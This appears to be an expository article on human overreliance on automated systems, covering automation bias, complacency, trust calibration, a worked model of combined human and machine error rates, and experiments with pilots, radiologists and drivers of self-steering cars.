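# Human overreliance on automated systems, and why the safety of AI-assisted decisions can depend on the operator

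## What overreliance on machines is

Overreliance on automation means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong and the user could have known or found out. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms developed most of the vocabulary decades ago, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Overreliance matters because many plans for using fallible machines safely rely on a person to catch their mistakes.

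In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor uses a program that reads the patient's record and suggests a drug and a dose. Its last hundred suggestions were right. The next is penicillin, to which the patient is allergic. The allergy is recorded in a letter from another hospital, which the doctor could open in two clicks. The doctor finds the suggestion plausible and signs the prescription without opening the letter.

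The doctor is the *operator*, the person who uses, supervises or approves the output of an automated system. Nothing goes to the pharmacy until she signs, so the hospital has a *human in the loop*, a person who must review or approve the machine's output before it takes effect. She made a *commission error* when she signed, because she acted on the machine's wrong advice. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. She would have made one if she had chosen the penicillin herself, the program had failed to show its usual allergy warning, and she had taken the missing warning to mean that the drug was safe.

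Both errors count as overreliance because the letter was available to read. She would have accepted a wrong output without overrelying on it if the allergy had not been recorded anywhere and the patient had been unconscious. Some researchers do not require that the user could have detected the error. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, defines overreliance as users starting to accept incorrect AI outputs, regardless of what they could have known. The narrower definition is better for judging an operator's checking because it excludes errors that no checking would have caught.

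*Complacency* is the habit of monitoring a machine less closely than its real error rate warrants. A doctor who opens one letter in ten is being sensible if the program errs once in a million cases and careless if it errs once in fifty. Her run of a hundred good suggestions does not establish which, because a program that errs at random once in fifty cases will still produce a hundred right answers in a row about 13% of the time. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds complacency mainly where other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It reports complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

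*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available information, including information that contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives two competing explanations of commission errors. People may cut their search short once the machine has supplied an answer, or they may see the contrary evidence and discount it. The doctor might never open the letter, or she might read the word "allergy" in it and sign anyway. Moving the letter onto the prescribing screen would help in the first case but do little in the second.

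The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Both are necessary, because a doctor could accept every correct suggestion just by approving everything, or avoid acting on any bad one by refusing everything. Refusing advice that would have improved the decision is called *algorithm aversion*.

### Where the ideas came from

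The usual starting point is a 1951 list of which work should go to people and which to machines. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), ten psychologists advising the American board that planned future air traffic control, set it out in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns under changing conditions, improvising, using past experience to make judgements, and reasoning from particular cases to general principles. They thought machines were better at fast or forceful movement, repetitive routine and computation. They qualified the list by warning that nobody could foresee what engineers would later build.

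Later readers mostly remember the comparison, but the same chapter also contains a warning about the doctor's job. Fitts and his co-authors doubted that a fully automatic system would work well with a person standing by to take over. To act in an emergency, the person must already know the current traffic situation and what happened shortly before. He must therefore stay alert throughout, and monitoring is one of the worst kinds of work for keeping anyone alert. Fitts and his colleagues concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. They proposed equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, noted in his foreword that readers might dispute this low opinion of human monitors, and that experiments could settle the matter.

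Thirty-two years later, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned the warning into an argument about automation in general. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to design him out. Bainbridge points out that designers make errors too, and that those errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. Designers can also automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" for which the designer may have provided little support. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

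Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. A once-expert operator who has only been watching may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. He then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own corrections. His knowledge of the plant also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. He also doesn't know the plant's current state well. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. He faces these problems when something has already gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

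She also argued, from laboratory studies of vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring must therefore be left to an alarm, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator write down readings at intervals does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

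Her most serious objection is that the company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the rules are fully specified, the computer applies them faster and to more variables than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which of its decisions to accept. The last irony she drew from this is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

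Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own but reasoned, in five pages, from other people's studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits. Some of her points apply to the hospital doctor better than others. The half-hour limit concerns a display on which almost nothing happens, whereas the doctor has a new suggestion to read with each patient. The difficulty of checking a superior machine applies to the doctor in part, because she cannot calculate doses as well as the program but can read a letter that it did not take into account. How well an operator can check a machine depends a good deal on whether she has information it lacks, or only the same information and less capacity to process it.

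Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist working with NASA, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. They shifted attention from people who get bored monitoring a machine to people who make decisions with a machine's advice. According to Skitka's report, engineers introduce decision aids to reduce human error, but the aids may create new kinds of error and new opportunities for it.

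A year later, Parasuraman, of the Catholic University of America, and Riley, of Honeywell, distinguished the use of automation from three ways it can go wrong. *Use* is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of the automation. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can appear as monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

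Parasuraman and Riley explain disuse by base rates. Suppose that a dangerous condition occurs in one case in a thousand, and that an alarm detects 99% of the dangerous cases and goes off wrongly in 1% of the safe ones. In a thousand cases it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns from experience to ignore the alarms will also ignore the one that is real. The fault lies partly with whoever set the threshold without considering how rare the condition was. Parasuraman and Riley therefore held that abuse by designers and managers can promote both misuse and disuse by operators. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, summarises earlier research as showing that operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much.

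### Why trust and reliance need separate measures

Lee and See (2004) argued in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance on machines but does not determine it, so excessive trust does not fully explain overreliance. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See connected the two through a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

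Operators' reliance on a machine often does not match their trust in it, because circumstances also affect what they do. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may judge that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own ability also affect the choice. A doctor may have a low opinion of a program and still accept its suggestions because she has only four minutes for each patient. Her acceptance rate would then overstate her trust, and a questionnaire about trust would not show how much she relies on the program.

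In Skitka's experiments, students in a simplified flight simulation worked with an automated aid that told them about events and how to respond. The experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and that all the other instruments were always accurate. Across 100 events the aid gave six wrong instructions, which the instruments contradicted. Participants followed 3.9 of the six on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none. Asked afterwards how accurate the aid's instructions had been, they gave an average estimate of about 82%, when the true figure was 94%. They had underrated the aid and overrelied on it in the same session. An estimate of accuracy is a belief, which is not the same as trust, and the participants gave theirs only at the end, perhaps with the aid's mistakes fresh in mind. Even so, the results are evidence that a low opinion of a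 machine does not protect people from its errors.

Lee and See also described three aspects of well-placed trust. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which leads to disuse. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large change in the machine's capability produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions or modes rather than to the whole machine. The doctor could be right about the program's overall accuracy and still go wrong by trusting it equally on doses, where it is excellent, and on allergies, where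 it misses whatever is in scanned letters.

Specificity matters more as machines take on a wider range of tasks. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called the abilities of leading general-purpose systems "jagged". These systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer tasks. An operator who relied on Fitts's list would have expected machines to do routine work reliably and reason poorly. Success on a hard question does not show that a jagged system will manage an easy one, so matching overall trust to overall capability, as Lee and See described, would give an operator little guidance on which answers to check.

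### The weakest-link claim and its rival

If operators overlook errors they could have caught, many failures may stem from poor checking. The *weakest-link claim* is that the operator's checking, more than the model's accuracy, limits the safety of a deployed system. Passi and Vorvoreanu give part of the reasoning. Policymakers and practitioners ask for more human oversight, which makes users "the last line of defense against AI failures", but overreliance makes it hard for those users to oversee the system's weaknesses. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that as AI systems have spread, so have incidents in which a system erred and its users failed to recognise or correct the error.

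Such incidents do not establish the claim, which is a comparison. They leave out how often operators caught the machine's errors and how much harm a more accurate model would have prevented. Whether the claim holds depends on how human and machine errors combine, and may differ between a hospital and a cockpit.

One objection to the claim that safety depends on the operator is that it blames operators for poor design. Bainbridge describes designers who leave people with tasks they cannot do, and Parasuraman and Riley trace some misuse to decisions made before the operator starts work. In the invented hospital, other people chose a program that could not read scanned letters, put the letter two clicks away and set the appointments at four minutes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the objection to human factors, the discipline that studies operators. According to the paper, the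 field tends to treat variability in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of its usual remedies would work without that variability. Variability includes both the doctor who departs from routine to phone the other hospital and the doctor who signs without looking. CSET groups the influences on automation bias into users, technical design and organisations, which is compatible with both positions.

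The two views can both be true. Errors may get past the operator more often than anywhere else, and this may be because of how others arranged her work. Who deserves the blame is a separate dispute, which accident investigators meet regularly. The practical disagreement is over whether to spend the next pound on a more accurate program, on the doctor's training, or on putting the allergy letter where she will see it.

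## How the errors of a person and a machine combine

A wrong result can get out of a system with a human in the loop in two ways. The machine errs and the operator lets the error through, or the machine is right and the operator changes its answer to a wrong one. Let m be the machine's error rate. The *catch rate*, c, is the share of the machine's errors that the operator corrects. The *wrong-override rate*, w, is the share of its correct outputs that she changes into errors. Errors she lets through make up m(1−c) of all cases, and errors she introduces make up (1−m)w, so the error rate of the pair is

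E = m(1−c) + (1−m)w

This follows from how the errors are counted, so it holds whatever causes them. An operator who notices an error but replaces it with another wrong answer has not caught it.

Suppose the hospital's prescribing program errs in 5% of cases, and the doctor catches 60% of its errors but replaces 1% of its correct suggestions with wrong ones. Then E = 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295, so the two together are wrong in 2.95% of cases, against 5% for the program alone. The hospital then buys a program that errs in only 2% of cases. The doctor sees fewer mistakes, checks less carefully and now catches only 20% of them. Then E = 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0258. Patients are slightly safer than before, but the 2.58% error rate is higher than the 2% they would face if nobody reviewed the new program's suggestions. These numbers are invented, but clinical experiments have measured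 real catch rates by giving participants deliberately wrong advice.

| In 10,000 cases | Program's errors | Errors the doctor catches | Errors she lets through | Errors she adds | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program, c = 0.6 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| New program, c = 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 98 | 258 |
| New program, c = 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 98 | 178 |

Review helps only if the operator removes more errors than she adds. If the program errs in a fraction m of cases, and the operator catches a fraction c of those errors but spoils a fraction w of the correct suggestions, review helps when mc > (1−m)w. For a doctor who spoils 1% of correct suggestions, c must exceed 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.19 with an old program that errs in 5% of cases, and 0.98 × 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.49 with a new one that errs in 2%. If she catches 30% of errors with either program, her review reduces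 errors with the old one and increases them with the new one. If the program erred once in a thousand cases, she would add more errors than she removed even if she caught every one of the program's errors.

### When the operator is the limit

The weakest-link claim compares two ways of making a system safer. If the operator's behaviour stays the same, cutting the machine's error rate by Δm lowers E by (1−c−w)Δm. Raising the catch rate by Δc lowers it by mΔc, and cutting the wrong-override rate by Δw lowers it by (1−m)Δw. The operator, and not the model, limits safety when the better checking that a hospital could get for a given sum would remove more errors than the better program it could get for the same sum:

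mΔc + (1−m)Δw > (1−c−w)Δm

With the old program, raising the catch rate by ten percentage points would remove 50 errors in 10,000 cases. Cutting the program's error rate from 5% to about 3.7% would have the same effect. With the new program and the inattentive doctor, raising the catch rate by ten points would remove only 20 errors, as would cutting the program's error rate from 2% to about 1.75%. When the catch rate is low, the machine's accuracy matters more because the operator stops fewer of its errors. A low catch rate is therefore not by itself evidence for the weakest-link claim.

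The claim is stronger when a more accurate machine makes people check less. In the table, the new program would have removed 117 errors if the doctor had stayed attentive, but it removed only 37. Her declining attention cancelled about two-thirds of the improvement. Once a machine is accurate enough, most of the remaining errors are the operator's own. Even with a perfect program, there would be 100 errors in 10,000 cases if the doctor still changed 1% of its correct suggestions to wrong ones.

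E also gives every error the same weight. Giving penicillin to an allergic patient can kill them, whereas an unnecessary switch to another antibiotic usually does little harm. A hospital that weighted errors by harm might reasonably keep a reviewer who adds more errors than she removes, if the ones she removes are much more harmful.

### Shared difficulty and influence

Suppose that without the program, the doctor chooses the wrong drug in 10% of cases. If her errors were independent of the program's, she would be right in 90% of the cases it gets wrong, and a planner might expect a catch rate of 0.9. Real catch rates can fall well below such an estimate for two reasons.

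People and machines tend to find the same cases hard. Take 1,000 patients, 900 with straightforward cases and 100 with difficult ones. The program errs on 9 of the straightforward cases and 41 of the difficult ones, which is 5% overall. The doctor alone errs on 5% of the straightforward cases and 55% of the difficult ones, which is 10% overall. Because most of the program's errors are on difficult cases, where she also errs often, she would make about 23 of its 50 errors herself. She could therefore be expected to catch at most about 54% of its errors, even if she always made up her mind before seeing its suggestion.

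The other reason is the suggestion's influence on her, which may change what she looks for, how long she looks and how she interprets what she finds. If she catches 40% of the program's errors when its suggestions are on her screen, shared difficulty accounts for the fall from 90% to 54%, and influence for the further fall to 40%. Telling her to be more sceptical might recover the 14 points lost to influence, but not the 36 lost to shared difficulty, which would require better information or a second reviewer with different weaknesses.

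To separate the effect of shared difficulty from the machine's influence, a researcher needs people who judge the same cases without the advice. Their error rate on the cases the machine got wrong measures the effect of shared difficulty, and any further errors among people who saw the advice come from its influence. The overall error rate of unaided doctors is not a suitable substitute, because it also includes the easy cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, points out that how often people agree with the machine doesn't show how the advice influenced them. A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore requires a record of the person's own prediction before she sees the machine's. Researchers can then compare the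 pair's results with those of the person alone, those of the machine alone, and the best result anyone could get by combining the two predictions.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, made this comparison in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. In one version, each radiologist read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that memory would fade. In another, they gave an unaided reading first and then an aided one. This order could have affected their answers, but the researchers found no sign that it changed diagnostic quality.

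The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. Yet showing radiologists its predictions did not improve their readings on average, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. Their readings got better where the AI was highly confident and worse where it was uncertain. The decline cannot be due to the uncertain cases being hard for radiologists as well as the AI, because the comparison is with unaided readings of the same kind of case. Giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their readings.

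### Counting the same evidence twice

A machine's influence can do harm even when the operator does not defer to it. Suppose the doctor reads a blood test and suspects an infection, and the program, which has read the same test, suggests an antibiotic. If she treats its suggestion as a second opinion, she becomes more confident without learning anything new. Economists use the term *correlation neglect* for treating pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT news office account of new research, describes a radiologist who assumes that her wrong diagnosis is verified because the AI agrees with her.

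The research itself is a mathematical model by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Evidence about a yes-or-no question comes in separate cues, some of which the person holds and some the AI. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each party sums up its cues in a log-likelihood ratio, a number that is positive when the evidence favours "yes", negative when it favours "no", and further from zero when the evidence is stronger. For independent evidence the right procedure is to add the two numbers. A person who neglects the overlap goes by the sign of

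ℓ(human) + β ℓ(AI)

where β is her trust in the AI, with β = 1 for full weight. The cues that both parties hold enter this sum twice.

A weak AI can then make her less accurate than she would be alone. This happens when the overlap λ exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is her trust, and the AI's capability, meaning the amount of evidence it has, is less than (β + 2λ − 2)/β times hers. With full trust and an overlap of 0.9, any AI with less than 80% of her capability makes her less accurate. The loss can be small. By the model's formulas, with that overlap, a person who is right 76% of the time alone would fall to about 75% at worst. Up to a point, a more capable AI increases the loss, because it gives her more evidence to count twice. Lower trust protects her from a weak AI that repeats what she knows, but she also uses less of what a strong one could add.

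*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, describes the benefit of AI assistance in general terms as the value of what the AI adds to a person's knowledge, minus a penalty for how imperfectly the person uses it. An accurate AI can therefore be a poor assistant if the person already has nearly all of its information.

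The data to which Kong and colleagues applied their model do not show people being harmed in this way. The data came from ChatBench, an existing experiment by other researchers, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both models from 2024. Help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and the data ruled out the possibility that they ignored the overlap completely. The overlap was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and at that level of trust it would have had to exceed about 0.86 to do harm. Workers helped by GPT-4o were right in 85% of cases, less often than GPT-4o alone (88%), because they relied on it too little.

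The radiologists' readings give better evidence of double-counting. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model that best fitted these readings had the radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and treating it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone would have left assistance beneficial, but neglecting the dependence can make it harmful for some combinations of evidence. So an operator can rely on a machine too little on average and still be misled by it in particular cases, and the average weight she gives it is a poor guide to her catch rate.

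### Alarms and the people who answer them

Many machines give an alert only when something seems wrong. The program's allergy warning is one of these, and it makes two kinds of errors, misses and false alarms. Signal detection theory describes an alarm by its sensitivity, which is how well it separates dangerous conditions from safe ones, and its threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it sounds. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and reducing both requires better sensitivity.

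Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to an alarm and a person working together, treating them as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors. They showed that the pair does not perform best at the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the alarm its own best balance of detections and false alarms. Adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload could improve the pair's performance a great deal. For example, suppose the operator investigates only when an alarm sounds. An alarm that detects 99% of dangers, but sounds so often that she investigates only half of its alarms, leads to action on about 50% of dangers. A less sensitive setting that detects 90% of dangers, and whose alarms she investigates 95% of the time, leads to action on about 86%.

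Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting as though there is a danger when the alarm sounds. *Reliance*, in his narrower sense of the word, is acting as though all is well when it is silent. Too much compliance produces commission errors, and too much reliance produces omission errors. An operator can be prone to one and not the other. She learns to doubt the alarm after false alarms, the "cry-wolf" effect, and to doubt its silence after misses. Lowering the alarm's threshold causes more false alarms and fewer misses, so it tends to weaken compliance and strengthen reliance.

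Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested the trade-off between misses and false alarms with student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while they watched a small display for aircraft that would come within three miles. They had the help of an alert that was right about three times in four. For every 80 aircraft, the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms in one experiment, and four misses and sixteen false alarms in the other. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alert less, but they flew better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are somewhat justified in accepting extra false alarms, because misses seem to do more harm.

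That conclusion may not carry over to rare dangers. In the version with more false alarms, 46 of every 80 aircraft were on a conflicting course, and 42 of the 58 alerts were genuine. If only one aircraft in a thousand were on such a course, and the alert kept the same sensitivity and threshold, about one alert in 500 would be genuine. Operators would then probably start to ignore the alerts, which is the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, Sorkin and Woods found that a person and machine together outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly infrequent.

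Wickens and Colcombe report from earlier experiments that people may also keep using an aid when its reliability falls below about 75%, even though they would do better to ignore it.

### Why rare errors get through

An operator who reviews a machine's output is also a detector. She must decide how much evidence of an error she needs before she intervenes. If errors are rare, most outputs that look slightly odd are correct, so she should require more evidence, but this stricter threshold lets more of the real errors through.

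The rarity of errors greatly affects how many an operator catches. Suppose her evidence separates wrong outputs from right ones by two standard deviations, and she wants to minimize the total number of missed errors and false alarms. With her best threshold, she catches 84% of the errors if half the outputs are wrong, 32% if 5% are wrong, and 17% if 2% are wrong. Her eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in all three cases. A low catch rate on rare errors therefore isn't enough to show that an operator was careless.

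Even with this sensible adjustment, an ideal operator and the machine together do slightly better than the machine alone. At an error rate of 2%, the operator catches 17% of the errors and spoils less than 0.2% of the correct outputs. The doctor who caught 20% and spoiled 1% did worse than the machine alone, so the doctor's review had some other flaw that this adjustment does not explain.

The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If letting an error through were 49 times as bad as spoiling a correct output, the operator facing a 2% error rate should use the same threshold as if half the outputs were wrong. She would again catch 84% of the errors, but she would also change or query about 16% of the correct outputs. Few workplaces would tolerate that many interventions, and a manager who complains about them is in effect asking her to catch fewer errors.

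An operator who rarely finds an error may also stop looking for them, which the calculation leaves out because it assumes that she examines every output with equal care. She then has worse evidence as well as a stricter threshold for judging an output wrong. She also has little chance to learn what the machine's errors look like.

### Whether it pays to check

Stopping may be reasonable. Let d be the chance that a check reveals an error if there is one, L the loss if the error goes through, and k the cost of checking. A check finds an error with probability md, so it pays when

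mdL > k

Suppose the new program errs in 2% of cases, and a doctor who opens the letter from the other hospital would catch half of those errors, at a cost of £3 in time. The check is worth making if the loss from a wrong prescription exceeds £3 / (0.02 × 0.5) = £300. The patient's average loss might be £20,000, which makes the check worth £200 to the patient. Most bad prescriptions are never traced to a letter the doctor did not open, so she might put her own expected loss at £200. That makes the check worth only £2 to her, less than the £3 of time it takes while other patients are waiting. Skipping the letter is therefore reasonable if she counts only her own losses, even though the expected benefit to the patient far exceeds the cost of opening it.

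Besides urging the doctor to check, the hospital could make her bear more of the loss or give her more time. It could also put the letter on the prescribing screen. That might cut the cost of reading it to 30p, and she would then check out of self-interest. These remedies illustrate Parasuraman and Riley's point about decisions made before the operator starts work.

If the program is accurate enough, though, checking costs more than it is worth to anyone. If it erred once in 5,000 cases, the same check would be worth £2 to the patient and would still cost £3. Even then, the rule overstates the value of checking, because it ignores the harm from checks that lead the doctor to change a correct suggestion. She also has to guess m, and a long run of good suggestions can lead her to underestimate it.

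A sensible policy of skipping some checks will let some errors through, and each of these counts as overreliance. Complacency is a stronger accusation, and Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were making it without the means to prove it. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation). They argued that researchers can't infer complacency from a missed signal until they have worked out how an ideal monitor would have divided her attention. An operator with five equally important instruments can look at only one at a time, so she will miss a brief flash on one of them four times in five, even if no better routine exists.

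One way to test whether people are complacent about automation is to compare how they monitor it with the ideal way to do so. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which a machine handles one of several tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and identifies the way with the lowest penalty. When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, people working with automation whose reliability was constant and high incurred a larger penalty than necessary, which is some evidence of complacency.

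The verdict still depends on the losses the researcher assumes. In that model the best way to monitor was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the rule mdL > k the operator should check a more reliable machine less often. It is also an open question whose loss L should measure. The doctor who leaves the letter unopened is monitoring optimally if L is her own loss, but she is complacent if L is the patient's.

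## Simulator experiments with pilots, drivers and system monitors

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know when the machine is wrong. At work, an error may go undiscovered for months, or forever. In a simulator, researchers can plant a *seeded error*, a deliberately wrong output, to see whether the operator notices. They can also give the same task to people with and without the machine, or change one feature of the machine and keep the rest the same.

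### Watching a machine while doing something else

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation affects performance. Participants supervised an automated system whose reliability stayed constant for some of them and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one.

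The difference disappeared when participants had nothing else to do, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability was constant. They could evidently have caught the failures they missed while busy. A hospital that tests how well its doctors catch errors when no other patients are waiting might therefore get a much better result than it would on the ward.

The comparison partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection that a missed signal does not prove complacency. Both groups had other tasks competing for their attention, so workload alone can't explain why one group missed more. But people with the variable system may have watched it more closely than they needed to, at the expense of their other work, and detection scores on one task can't show whether they did.

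In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explained overreliance mainly in terms of attention. Operators have limited attention and several tasks that need it. The automated task seems to need it least, so they give more to the others. Because the machine is usually right, nothing bad happens, which encourages them to watch it even less. If they notice a failure, they may watch more closely for a time, until another run of good performance reassures them.

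They proposed that automation bias depends partly on the same process. Skitka's report gave two explanations for the bias, that an operator cuts her search short or that she discounts contrary evidence. She may also look at the evidence without taking it in. In the hospital, the doctor's eyes could pass over the word "allergy" while she was thinking about the next patient, and she would sign the prescription without weighing the letter against the program's suggestion.

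### People with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom flew a basic flight simulator with the aid while the other half relied on the instruments alone. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. The students without it performed better, and Aviation Today reports that the aided students' response rate was far lower. Both groups did the same task with the same instruments, so the task's difficulty cannot explain the gap.

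Skitka's simulations do not show that people generally do better without decision aids. The instruments were always accurate, so a student who read them all had the information she needed. The aid could save her effort, but it gave her no new information, so it was much more able to harm her decisions than to improve them. By contrast, the prescribing program calculates doses better than the doctor can, and removing it would eliminate the program's errors but bring back the doctor's.

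Students might also be poor stand-ins for professionals. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested airline pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace many of the old dials. The simulated flights gave the pilots opportunities for both omission and commission errors. In one event, the automation gave a false engine-fire warning that the other evidence did not support.

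When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there, which researchers later called "phantom memory". A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may sincerely believe that several indicators confirmed the fire. She then has no reason to think she relied too heavily on the warning, and asking her what she checked will not reveal the error. In later experiments with students and professional pilots, both automation bias and the phantom memory of the engine fire persisted when people worked in two-person crews instead of alone.

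Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, and found that this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the results, so it is weaker evidence than the experimental comparison. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation. If so, getting careless pilots to say they feel accountable would not reduce their errors.

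### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

The attention account suggests that making people look should help. Engineers and psychologists at the car maker Volvo tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), which reports three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving. The experiments used a real car rather than a simulator, but the researchers controlled everything that happened on the track.

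Each participant sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself and kept its distance from a car in front, mostly at 70 km/h. After half an hour, the cars approached an obstacle, either a stationary inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The participant could see it briefly from a bend, about 14 seconds before their car would reach it, until the lead car hid it again. The lead car then swerved around the obstacle, leaving the participant about three seconds to react.

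In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole route, but asked them to supervise it. No system reminded them to watch the road. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at a stretch, the longest glance lasted almost 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself. Six drivers steered away, only one of them before the automatic braking began.

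Those drivers had some excuse, given what the researchers had told them about the car. In the next two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle, and the researchers told drivers that they were responsible for intervening. In the second experiment, drivers read a two-page manual. In the third, they had a 30-minute lesson with videos, which stated that the system did not detect objects on the road. An observer watched each driver's eyes on video and triggered a warning when the driver looked away for too long. Half the drivers in the third experiment also received a warning if they took their hands off the wheel.

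| Preparation | Reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 16 | 5 |
| 30-minute lesson | Eyes on the road | 30 | 7 |
| 30-minute lesson | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, as intended. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers in the first experiment. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the obstacle. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Neither the lesson nor holding the wheel came close to eliminating these crashes. However, the differences between the rows of the table are well within what chance would produce, so the experiments do not show that the lesson was useless or that holding the wheel made things worse.

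Most drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it was not going to act. One said he had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. But they gave these ratings after the crash, when saying they had trusted the car was also a way to explain what they had done. Victor and colleagues concluded that many of these drivers had been paying attention and saw the obstacle, but wrongly expected the car to deal with it.

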